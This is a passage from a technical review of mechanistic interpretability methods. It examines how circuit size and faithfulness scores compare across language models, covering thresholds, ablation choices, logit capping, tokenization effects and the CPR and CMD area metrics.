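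| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 1,396 | 12.2% | 0.28 | 1,396 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 3,444 | 4.3% | 0.29 | 2,073 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 939 | 9.4% | 0.48 | 1,425 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2,097 | 2.6% | 0.50 | 2,097 |

Makou and colleagues conclude that circuits become sparser as models get larger. With one exception, larger models' circuits do contain a smaller percentage of the graph's edges, but they don't contain fewer edges. From Pythia-70m to Pythia-410m, the circuit grows eightfold, and its share of the graph falls only because the graph grows 61-fold.

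The exception is Pythia-1b, which keeps a larger share of its edges than the smaller Pythia-410m. The paper attributes this to Pythia-1b having fewer layers and heads, which means its circuit has fewer edges but its full graph is also much smaller. Pythia-160m has about a sixth of Pythia-1b's parameters but a graph of similar size, and its circuit takes up a similar share. The percentage of edges kept therefore tracks the size of the graph more closely than the size of the model.

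For Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b, the choice of unit makes no difference. Pythia-1.4b's circuit has 39% fewer edges, but the researchers used a stricter threshold for Pythia-410m, and Pythia-1.4b's circuit reproduces the full model less closely, with a divergence of 0.50 against 0.29. At a common threshold the two circuits are almost the same size, with 2,073 and 2,097 edges, so the 39% gap is not good evidence that the larger model needs fewer edges to copy.

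The other pair of models with similar graphs shows the same pattern. At the common threshold, Pythia-160m's circuit has 1,396 edges and Pythia-1b's has 1,425. On this task, models with similar graphs have similar circuit sizes, even if one has several times as many parameters, but five models are too few to establish a rule. A common threshold can also bias comparisons between graphs of different sizes, because ACDC applies it to one edge at a time and small losses can add up further in a graph with more edges to remove.

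A second task shows how much the threshold matters. Makou and colleagues had the models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The curtains near the scaffold". This time the larger model has both the stricter threshold and the larger circuit, with an average of 386 edges in Pythia-1.4b and 133 in Pythia-410m. Pythia-160m, Pythia-410m and Pythia-1b all used the same threshold, and their circuits have fairly close counts of 99, 133 and 151 edges, although the largest full graph has about eight times as many edges as the smallest. As a percentage of the full graph, the circuits therefore range from 0.17% to 1.5%.

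Circuit size also depends on the discovery method, and the effect differs between models. When Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to build copying circuits at the sizes ACDC had found, the circuits rarely gave the right answer (15% of the time in Pythia-160m and 2% in Pythia-1.4b). To recover at least half of the full model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC in Pythia-70m, three times as many in Pythia-410m and five times as many in Pythia-1.4b. Its circuits in the last two models were about the same size, at roughly 10,000 edges each, whereas ACDC's circuit was much smaller in Pythia-1.4b than in Pythia-410m. The "smallest circuit" in a paper is the smallest one that its method found, so if the method works less well in larger models, their circuits will look larger than they need to be.

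Even when the method is the same, the search may differ between models. For example, memory limits restricted ACDC to 64 prompts for each copying circuit in Pythia-1.4b, compared with 256 in the two smallest models.

### The circuit reported and the circuit tested

A circuit's reported size is meaningful only if the researcher tested a circuit of that size. Edge-level evaluation does test a circuit of the reported size. Source-level evaluation also keeps each node's unselected outgoing edges, so the circuit it tests can be many times larger.

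Makou and colleagues tested the circuits in the table at edge level. They measured the effect of source-level evaluation on the core, the smaller set of edges that appears in the circuits for all five conditions. Source-level evaluation raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70m and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4b, from 12% to about 97%. This inflation is often large for the cores, but it could be smaller for a full circuit, which is already accurate at edge level.

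A gap of 85 points is possible because source-level evaluation can keep many more edges than the circuit contains. The core has roughly 600 edges, about 27% of the average Pythia-1.4b circuit. If those edges start from a quarter of the model's nodes, spread evenly over the layers, source-level evaluation keeps about 20,000 edges, so the score would be for a circuit more than 30 times the reported size.

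This inflation affects comparisons between models because it is much greater in the largest model than in the smallest. Suppose a researcher enlarges each circuit until it reaches 90% accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, the core of about 600 edges would already pass at source level, whereas the circuit that reaches 92% at edge level has 2,097 edges. A study that used source-level evaluation throughout could find that larger models need smaller circuits only because each selected edge adds more unselected edges in those models.

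### Matching models on loss

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, compared two kinds of model at a fixed task loss. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. The idea is that a neuron with few connections can't spread a concept over many parts of the model, so the circuits should be easier to separate and understand.

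The researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense one that had a similar pretraining loss, so the two were about equally good at predicting code in general. Otherwise, the weaker model might have simpler circuits just because it does less. They also found that longer training generally improved the pretraining loss but made the circuits larger, so two models with identical graphs can differ in circuit size because one trained for longer.

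The comparison used 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, the researchers learned a mask that removes as much of the model as possible while keeping the task loss at a target, usually 0.15. A removed part outputs its average value over the training text. The researchers tuned the search settings separately for each pair of model and task, using 256 pruning runs per pair. Without this tuning, a model could seem to need a large circuit only because the settings suited it poorly.

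At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. The ratio was roughly the same at every target loss tested, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, as some rankings of circuit size do.

An edge budget depends on what counts as an edge. Gao and colleagues define an edge as a single nonzero weight connecting two nodes, where a node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one coordinate that a block takes from the residual stream or adds to it. Their circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Under their definition, one MLP block of GPT-2 Small has about 4.7 million edges, while the model graph used elsewhere has 32,491 for the whole model. A circuit with 16 times fewer weights may not have fewer connections between heads and MLP blocks.

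The search also removes nodes rather than edges, and the researchers then count the remaining edges, which favours the sparse model. Suppose the search keeps 20 input coordinates and 10 neurons in both models. In the dense model nearly all the weights between them are nonzero, which gives about 200 edges. If only one in ten is nonzero in the sparse model, the same nodes give 20 edges. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to prune edges directly. Doing so might narrow the gap, since the dense model could drop its least important weights. But anyone explaining these node-pruned circuits weight by weight would still have ten times as many weights to explain in the dense one.

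The same paper provides rare evidence on width. Gao and colleagues made their models wider while keeping the number of layers and the number of nonzero weights the same. The wider models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. One reason may be that each neuron or channel has fewer nonzero weights. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a given width also shrank the circuits, but it made the models worse at predicting code. A researcher who looked only at a graph of heads and MLP blocks might miss the effect of width, because the number of edges in that graph doesn't depend on it.

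These results come from small models, most with 8 layers and a width of 2,048. The researchers found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also caution that settings changed between experiments, so numbers from different plots are hard to compare. The factor of 16 comes from a single plot, so this caution doesn't undermine it, but combining it with circuit sizes from elsewhere in the paper would be unsafe.

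### Animacy circuits at 85% faithfulness

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* applies the fixed-faithfulness rule to four models with very different graphs. The task is to predict whether a sentence will continue with a person or a thing. "The victim was examined by the" should continue with a person, such as a doctor, and "The victim was blinded by the" with something like a flash. The task score is the model's average logit for more than 400 nouns for people, minus its average logit for a similar number of nouns for things and events.

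After scoring the edges, the study combines those that enter a head's query, key and value by summing their absolute scores, so that opposite effects can't cancel. It then tests increasingly large budgets and chooses the first that meets the 85% target. The table gives the results, with graph sizes calculated from the edge formula. These sizes reproduce the published share of 1.74% for Qwen and the range of 7–13% for the other three models.

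| Model | Merged edges in graph | Edges in circuit | Share of graph | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11,611 | 1,342 | 11.6% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46,326 | 4,992 | 10.8% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 238,323 | 16,806 | 7.1% | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 689,599 | 12,017 | 1.7% | 0.86 |

Qwen's circuit is by far the smallest as a percentage of its graph's edges, but the second largest by edge count. The percentages fall as graph size increases, as one would expect if the graph grew faster than the circuit. The table doesn't show whether Qwen handles animacy more compactly or simply has more edges that are irrelevant to the task.

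The distinction affects one of the paper's explanations. On sentences from another dataset, Qwen's circuit was right only 33% of the time, compared with 70% for Gemma's and more than 90% for the other two. The paper suggests that Qwen's circuit may be more sensitive to a change of data because it is much smaller than the others. It is smaller only as a share of its model's graph, since it has more than twice as many edges as Gemma's circuit and nine times as many as GPT-2 Small's. The explanation therefore works only if a circuit's robustness depends on its share of the graph, which the paper doesn't test.

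The sizes are also approximate. The budgets tested in Qwen include 8,836, 12,017 and 16,344 edges, each 36% larger than the one before, so the smallest sufficient circuit could have anywhere between 8,836 and 12,017 edges. Llama's circuit overshoots the target with a faithfulness of 0.92, so testing more closely spaced budgets would probably have produced a smaller circuit.

Each model's circuit also comes from a different set of sentences, because the study keeps only the sentence pairs on which that model gets both predictions right. When the researchers repeated the search with the same models and method on the 3,076 pairs that all four models got right, Qwen's circuit shrank by 26%, to 8,836 edges. The other three circuits stayed the same size.

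Changing the answer words had a much larger effect. In another test, the researchers dropped the final "the" from each sentence, replaced the nouns with names of people and names of places, organisations and other things, and searched for new circuits at the same 85% target. Gemma's circuit stayed at 4,992 edges, while GPT-2 Small's fell to 995 and Qwen's to 8,836. Llama's fell from 16,806 edges to 1,358, from the largest of the four circuits to the second smallest. Llama had only 926 usable sentence pairs in this test, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but a twelvefold change is larger than most of the differences between models in the table.

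The table shows that in each of the four models, a circuit with less than 12% of the merged edges reproduces at least 85% of the animacy effect on sentences that the model gets right. It doesn't support ranking the models by how localised their handling of animacy is.

The study's best evidence that the models are similar comes from ablating the same number of edges in each. When the researchers ablated only the 20 highest-scoring edges, faithfulness fell to between 0.01 and 0.06 in all four models. Other sets of 20 high-ranking edges did far less damage. Twenty edges are 0.17% of GPT-2 Small's graph and 0.003% of Qwen's, but whether the budget is a count or a percentage hardly matters here. A 0.17% budget would be more than 1,000 edges in Qwen, and ablating 20 already eliminated nearly all of the effect.

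## Putting faithfulness scores on a common scale

Once a researcher has set a size limit for each circuit, the circuits' scores still have to mean the same thing in both models. Faithfulness puts every model on a scale where the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Dividing by the gap between their raw scores removes some differences between models, but others remain, and a small gap magnifies them.

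### What the ratio cancels

Suppose that one model's logit differences are *a* times as large as another's, plus a constant *b*. Replacing every m in the formula with a·m + b gives

[(a·m(C) + b) − (a·m(∅) + b)] / [(a·m(N) + b) − (a·m(∅) + b)] = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The subtractions remove b and the division removes a. Doubling all of a model's logits, or adding a constant bias towards one of the two answers, therefore leaves its faithfulness unchanged. The plain difference between the circuit's score and the full model's doubles when the logits double. Mueller and colleagues chose the ratio because it gives 0 and 1 a fixed meaning.

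The cancellation works only if a and b are the same for the circuit, the full model and the empty circuit. Many output measures break this condition because they are nonlinear. For example, suppose two models choose between two answers, with logit differences of 4 and 8. Both empty circuits score 0, and each circuit recovers half of its model's logit difference.

| Measure | Full model at 4, circuit at 2 | Full model at 8, circuit at 4 |
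|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness from logit differences | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Faithfulness from probability differences | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| KL divergence between full model and circuit | 0.073 | 0.016 |
| Share of the empty circuit's KL divergence removed | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Once a model is almost certain of an answer, a larger logit difference hardly changes its probabilities. A confident model's circuit can therefore lose half of the logit difference and keep nearly all of the probability. KL divergence also depends on how certain the full model is. If the logit difference falls from 1 to 0, the divergence is 0.11, but if it falls from 8 to 7, the divergence is only 0.0002. Makou and colleagues report divergences for their copying circuits of 0.24 in Pythia-70m and 0.50 in Pythia-1.4b. These values are hard to compare without knowing how certain each model was.

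Some studies use more than one measure. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, applied EAP-IG to ten tasks in Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and three Qwen3 models. They scored nine tasks by logit difference and the tenth, in which the model names a category ("roses, and other" should continue with "flower"), by probability difference. Circuits with 2.5% of the edges scored 0.94 on this tenth task in Qwen3-8B and 0.43 in Gemma-2 2B, but some of that gap could come from differences in the models' confidence. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* considered a probability measure but rejected it, partly because the scores fell in a narrow range.

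### Gemma-2's capped logits

Logit differences aren't always comparable across models either. Gemma-2 passes each final logit through the function 30 × tanh(logit/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. This compresses large logits more than small ones, so adding the same amount to every raw logit changes both the logit differences and the probabilities, which it wouldn't do in most models. For example, raw logits of 10 and 6 end up 3.7 apart, while raw logits of 25 and 21 end up only 2.3 apart.

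Ablation could easily cause such a shift. Suppose the full model has raw logits of 25 and 21 for the two answers, the circuit has 10 and 6, and the empty circuit gives both answers the same logit. The circuit reproduces the raw difference of 4 exactly, but after the cap its difference is 3.7 and the full model's is 2.3, so its faithfulness is about 1.6.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measured how much the cap matters in a related kind of experiment, where researchers overwrite part of a hidden state. The paper's formula for the largest effect such an intervention can have was off by a median of 2.1–5.6% in the models without a cap and by 28% in Gemma-2. Removing the cap while keeping the weights, prompts and hidden states the same eliminated most of Gemma-2's extra error. Researchers comparing Gemma-2 with other models can compute logit differences before the cap, but those scores no longer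 describe the released model's output.

### When the gap is small

The same error in a raw score can be trivial in one model and large in another. The table shows two invented cases.

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 0.5 |
| Empty circuit | −4 | 0.3 |
| Circuit | 2 | 1.0 |
| Gap between full model and empty circuit | 8 | 0.2 |
| Faithfulness | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 |
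| Change if the circuit's score is off by 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.5 |

An error in the empty circuit's score changes both the numerator and the denominator. In the narrow case, this changes faithfulness even more than an error in the circuit's score does. If the empty circuit scores 0.4 instead of 0.3, faithfulness rises from 3.5 to 6. In the wide case, the two changes largely offset each other, and the same error moves faithfulness by only about 0.003.

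The narrow-gap circuit looks much worse on the ratio scale, where its score is 2.5 away from the ideal value of 1 and the wide-gap circuit's is 0.25 away. In logits, however, the narrow-gap circuit is closer to its full model, differing by 0.5 compared with 2 for the wide-gap circuit.

The gap depends partly on which corrupted prompts the researcher chooses. When the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", the two have opposite correct answers, and an empty circuit can score −4. If the corrupted prompt favours neither answer, like the Bob sentence in the IOI task, an empty circuit scores near 0 and the gap is about half as wide.

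Faithfulness scores like 3.5 do occur. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studies sentence openings that allow two readings. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" starts a new clause. The paper builds circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that express an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For these sentences, a 65-feature circuit in Pythia-70m had a faithfulness of 3.48, and a 182-feature circuit in Gemma-2 2B had a faithfulness of 0.23. For openings such as "The guitarist knew the song", the scores were 0.20 in Pythia-70m and 0.07 in Gemma-2 2B.

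Hanna and Mueller think the 3.48 arises because the circuit lacks many features that favour the comma. They found that faithfulness moved towards 1, though not steadily, as they admitted more features. They don't attribute the 3.48 to a small gap, but the two explanations are compatible. If the features for the two readings nearly cancel in the full model, its overall preference is weak, and a circuit with too few features on one side will have a preference many times stronger. The raw scores would show how much of the 3.48 comes from the full model's weak preference.

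A second division can add to the problem. Kisako and colleagues tested how well each task's circuit performs the other tasks, and for their main charts they divided each result by the faithfulness of the target task's own circuit. One of their tasks is to name the part of an expression to calculate first, such as "2 * 5" in "6 + 2 * 5". In Gemma-2 2B, that task's own circuit scores 0.24 on it and the category-naming circuit scores 0.26, so the second division gives 1.08. In Qwen3-8B, the scores are 0.57 and 0.31, which gives 0.54. The second division makes the category-naming circuit look twice as good at this task in Gemma as in Qwen, although its faithfulness before that division is lower in Gemma.

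### Averaging over prompts

Some researchers compute faithfulness for a whole dataset by averaging the raw scores over all prompts and dividing once. Others compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. Suppose the empty circuit scores 0 on two prompts. On one, the full model scores 4 and the circuit 3. On the other, the full model scores 0.1 and the circuit 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 3.5/4.1, or 0.85, but the average of the ratios is (0.75 + 5)/2, or 2.88.

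The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the per-prompt ratios, in which each prompt's weight is the gap between the full model and the empty circuit. Prompts on which the model barely prefers one answer over the other therefore count for very little. In an unweighted average of ratios, they count as much as any other prompt, and one of them can dominate the result. Hanna and Mueller average per-prompt ratios, and their dataset has only 24 sentences of each type, so a single sentence with a ratio of 60 would add 2.5 to the average.

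The animacy study also averages per-prompt ratios. In Qwen 3 4B, the gap is 4.22 between "The robe was tailored by the" and "The robe was faded by the", and 0.053 between "The program was reviewed by the" and "The program was encrypted by the". An error of 0.01 in the circuit's score changes the ratio by 0.002 for the robe pair and by 0.19 for the program pair. The study required a gap above 0.5 for the pairs it used to find circuits but not for those it used to test them. Only about 1% of each model's pairs have gaps below 0.5, so they probably have little effect on the average unless some of their ratios are extreme.

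You can't always tell from a paper's citations which version it uses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the ratio of averages and Hanna and Mueller take the average of ratios, but both cite the same earlier work for their metric.

### How the measuring procedure changes the score

Much of the concern about faithfulness scores goes back to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They describe an ablation experiment by six choices:

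- Granularity: whether the parts are layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons or learned features.
- Component: whether the researcher ablates nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output.
- Value: whether the replacement is zero, noise, an average or an activation from another prompt.
- Token positions: whether the ablation applies everywhere or depends on the positions named in the circuit.
- Direction: whether the researcher removes information from a clean run or restores it to a corrupted one.
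- Set: whether the researcher changes the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then retested three published circuits.

Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, which originally recovered 87% of the logit difference. The original test ablated whole nodes, replaced their activations with averages, and treated token positions separately. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the scores substantially. Using activations from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered them, though the drop was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores also fell when the ablation ignored token positions. Ablating edges at specific positions, the procedure closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

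The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average used for ablation. It was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and higher when the researchers averaged per-prompt percentages instead of dividing one average by another. Scores on individual prompts were often far above or below the mean. The middle half of them spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend testing a circuit's worst case as well as its average.

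The next circuit completes the documentation of a Python function in a four-layer, attention-only model. The researchers who found it ablated nodes, replacing their activations with those from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better with average activations than with activations from another prompt. The original researchers might have trusted their circuit more or less if they had tried one of these edge ablations, depending on which they chose.

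The last circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing the whole model's activations with average activations leaves an accuracy of about 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about another athlete lowers accuracy to 0%, because that athlete always plays a different sport and the ablation supplies that wrong answer. The zero point of the scale therefore depends on the type of ablation. The circuit's own score also fell to 0% under the second ablation, but its discoverers were trying to find where the model recalls the fact and did not propose a full circuit.

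Miller and colleagues studied such differences in toy transformers whose algorithm is known exactly. In one, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The correct circuit must include this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but can omit it when activations are swapped in from another prompt, which preserves that information. Three discovery methods seemed to make mistakes on the toy models until the researchers defined the correct circuits with the same ablation the methods used. The methods then recovered the circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. In IOI, for example, a circuit tested with zero ablation must predict that a name comes next as well as which name it is, while a circuit tested with average activations only has to select the name.

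### The same ablation in two models

A comparison between models should at least use the same ablation in both. But Miller and colleagues tested each circuit in a single model, so their results don't show whether the same ablation disturbs two models equally. Zero ablation may not, because it removes a head's average output, which could matter a great deal in one model and hardly at all in another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, with no reason to expect it to be neutral.

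Makou and colleagues provide some of the best evidence, because they ran the same copying task in all five Pythia models they studied. Under zero ablation of individual edges, their circuits' accuracy fell to at most 0.5% in the models with 410 million or more parameters. With average activations instead of zeros, circuits in all five models kept 14–68% accuracy. Even with average activations, however, the core of edges shared by most circuits reached 28–32% accuracy in the two smallest models but at most 0.5% in the three largest. The number of ablated edges probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Pythia-1b, one of the three largest, has a smaller graph than Pythia-160m.

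The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues shows a similar effect on circuit discovery. They always tested circuits with activations from counterfactual prompts, but they varied the ablation values that edge attribution patching used to find the circuits. On IOI, switching from average to counterfactual activations improved GPT-2 Small's CMD (its average distance from perfect faithfulness) from 0.29 to 0.03, but Qwen-2.5's only from 0.18 to 0.15. This moved GPT-2 Small from last to second among the four models.

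*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) ablated attention heads in Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. For several languages in the larger model, a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" had the highest zero-ablation faithfulness, above the circuit itself, although removing those heads hurt the model far less than removing the circuit's heads. The paper suggests that a high score under zero ablation can come from redundancy, or from removing heads that interfere with the task.

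Some results vary less with the ablation value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 Small by their effect after other heads are ablated, to find those that take over when others fail. Its ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whether the replacement was zero, an average, a random sample or noise. A ranking based on ablating one head at a time scored lower and varied more, from 0.603 to 0.753. This shows that a method can be robust to the ablation value, but the evidence comes from only one model and one task.

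Using counterfactual activations has its own drawback. Gao and colleagues note that patching between paired prompts misses any part of the mechanism whose activation varies from pair to pair but not within a pair. They found that average activations gave much more complete circuits, though they acknowledge that averages can put the model in states it never normally reaches. It is therefore worth running a comparison with both kinds of ablation, because a ranking of two models that holds under both is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

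### Models that can't do the task

The faithfulness formula compares a circuit with its own full model, regardless of how well that model performs the task. In Kisako and colleagues' results, Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of short calculations right, and its circuit for them has a faithfulness of 0.58. The model gets only 11% of maths word problems right, yet its circuit for those scores 0.92. The higher score means that the word-problem circuit reproduces more of the model's preference between two answers.

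In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the differences in competence are extreme.

| Task accuracy | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Subtraction | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Easy science questions | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Hard science questions | 0.03 | 0.79 |

The multiple-choice questions have four options, so GPT-2 Small's 6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, and it must often answer with something other than one of the option letters. One could still calculate a faithfulness score from the logit difference between two letters, but it would describe the relative logits of two answers GPT-2 Small seldom gives, and the gap in the denominator might well be close to zero. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally perform a task well for such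 an analysis to be meaningful, and they report GPT-2 Small's circuit scores only for IOI.

Researchers often deal with smaller differences by keeping only the prompts that a model gets right. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four models judge worked sums, some with errors such as "5 + 8 = 16". Accuracy ranged from about 60% for Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 99% for its maths-specialised version. For each model, they kept the prompts it judged correctly and enlarged the circuit until its faithfulness was between 99% and 101%. Every model then has a clear preference for its circuit to explain. But the weaker model's circuit describes only how it handles the prompts it gets right, which may be the easier ones, while the stronger model's circuit covers nearly all the prompts.

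Filtering can also change the mix of prompts. Phi-3 Mini judged about 90% of the sums correctly, but its accuracy across the eight sentence templates had a standard deviation of 27 points. The spread would be roughly that large if the model failed most of the prompts from one template and almost none from the other seven. In that case, the filter would remove most of that template's prompts for Phi-3 alone.

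### Tokens and whole answers

The same text can pose different tasks for two models, because most of these scores depend only on the next token. Llama-3.1 encodes a two-digit number as one token, so its logit difference between 27 and 18 compares two complete answers. Gemma-2 encodes each digit separately, so its logit difference compares only the first digits, "2" and "1". If the alternatives were 27 and 21, their first tokens would be identical in Gemma-2 and the logit difference would be zero. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of their arithmetic circuits because both models split numbers into digits.

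Kisako and colleagues included Gemma-2 and handled the problem by filtering the prompts separately for each model family. They required the right and wrong answers to start with different tokens and the paired prompts to have the same number of tokens. A pair with the answers 27 and 21 could therefore remain in Llama's test but not in Gemma's. On short calculations, Llama-3.1 8B's circuit scores 0.58 and Gemma-2 2B's scores 0.41, but Llama's score is for the whole number and Gemma's is for only the first digit.

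The animacy study used a stricter filter, keeping only sentence pairs whose key noun and verb are single tokens in all four models. This reduced 16,305 pairs to 9,532. The lists of answer words still differ slightly between models. GPT-2 Small's score averages over 450 nouns that refer to people, and Llama's and Qwen's over 401, because fewer of the nouns are single tokens in those two models.

Scoring the whole answer would avoid some of these problems. Kisako and colleagues tried this in Qwen3-8B, though not in Llama-3.1 8B, on four tasks whose answers can take several tokens. They kept the circuits found from first tokens and changed only the score, to the average log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The results hardly changed for calculations written in words. The clearest difference was in the task of naming the part to calculate first, where circuits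 for subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns and category naming all scored lower on the whole of "2 * 5" than on the "2" alone. Scoring only the first token had made these unrelated circuits seem more useful for the task than they were.

Scoring whole answers creates another scale problem. At the first token, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the logit difference, because both answers share the same normalising term. From the second token on, the model predicts the right and wrong answers from different preceding text, so the normalising terms no longer cancel and doubling the logits no longer doubles the score. Averaging per token also makes the score depend on how many tokens each model's tokenizer splits the answer into. Researchers who score whole answers should therefore report the first-token score as well.

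### Remedies and their limits

The simplest protection against unstable ratios is to require a minimum gap between the scores of the full model and the empty circuit. An error in the circuit's score changes faithfulness by that error divided by the gap. If the score is uncertain by 0.1 and faithfulness should be accurate to 0.05, the gap must be at least 2. However, a fixed minimum in logits is unfair to models with small logits, because it reintroduces the dependence on logit scale that the ratio removed. It is better to set the minimum as a multiple of the gap's standard error in each model, and to report how many prompts this excludes for each model.

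Reporting the raw scores of the circuit, the full model and the empty circuit takes almost no effort and lets readers spot a small gap. Kisako and colleagues advise readers to consult absolute scores for this reason. The detailed tables in their appendix undo the second division but not the first, so they list a score of 1.60 for Llama-3.1 8B's subject-verb agreement circuit but not the gap used to calculate it.

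Testing models only on prompts they all get right addresses a different problem, which is that some models are better at the task than others. When the animacy study repeated its search on sentence pairs that all four models got right, faithfulness changed by no more than 0.02 in the three models whose circuits stayed the same size. Those models were already about equally good at the task, so this is little evidence about pairs like GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1 8B. Models that get the same prompts right can also differ in confidence. For "The house was planned by the" and "The house was battered by the", the gap is 3.6 in Llama and 5.1 in Gemma. And if two models succeed on few of the same prompts, the shared set may leave out the cases where they work differently.

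*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes a more ambitious common unit, the amount of pretraining compute that would give the same loss. Earlier work had scored an autoencoder by the share of loss it recovered compared with setting the activations to zero. But zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Suppose the loss is 2.0 in the intact model, 10 after zero ablation and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction then scores 95%. But if loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a model with a loss of 2.4 needs only about 2.6% of the compute of one with a loss of 2.0. The paper reports that replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features gave the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

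This unit doesn't depend on an empty circuit, and it has the same meaning in models whose losses are on different scales. It would be harder to apply to circuits. The autoencoder was tested on general language modelling, where loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but a circuit covers one narrow task, on which performance may stay flat and then improve suddenly. Researchers would need a curve of task loss against compute for each model family, from models trained in the same way at many sizes. On a task like addition, where GPT-2 Small gets nothing right, a wide range of compute budgets could give the same loss on the flat part of the curve.

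## Reducing a faithfulness curve to one number

A faithfulness score describes one circuit. To judge a discovery method, researchers usually use its ranking of the edges to build circuits of different sizes, from a tiny fraction of the graph up to the whole model, and plot faithfulness against size. Many papers then reduce this curve to a single area. The result depends on which sizes the researchers test, how they space them on the axis and how many edges the model has.

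### Computing CPR and CMD

MIB, the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, summarizes the faithfulness curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. If a circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, its CPR improves but its CMD worsens.

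The curve has ten points, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The last point is the full model, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, therefore asked entrants in a competition based on MIB for only nine circuits. The trapezoidal rule gives the area: average the faithfulness at two neighbouring sizes, multiply by the distance between the sizes, and add up the results. CMD does the same with |1 − f| in place of the faithfulness f. This amounts to a weighted sum with fixed weights:

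| Share of edges | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.0075 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

CPR and CMD score a ranking of edges rather than a single circuit, which fits the benchmark's stated aim of comparing discovery methods. The circuits behind the two scores also differ, because the benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute value for CMD. The signed ranking puts edges that help the right answer first, while the absolute ranking also places edges that work strongly against it near the top. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a paper on edge selection, found that the absolute ranking can let in too many of these negative edges and make the circuit less faithful. Because the rankings differ, a reader can't work out a method's CMD from its CPR.

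### The score for recovering nothing

Suppose a circuit recovers none of the behaviour until it contains every edge, so its faithfulness is 0 at the first nine sizes and 1 at the last. The trapezoidal rule interpolates linearly over the final interval, from 50% to 100% of the edges, which gives an area of 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25. An edge ranking therefore gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 even when none of the smaller circuits it produces recovers any of the behaviour.

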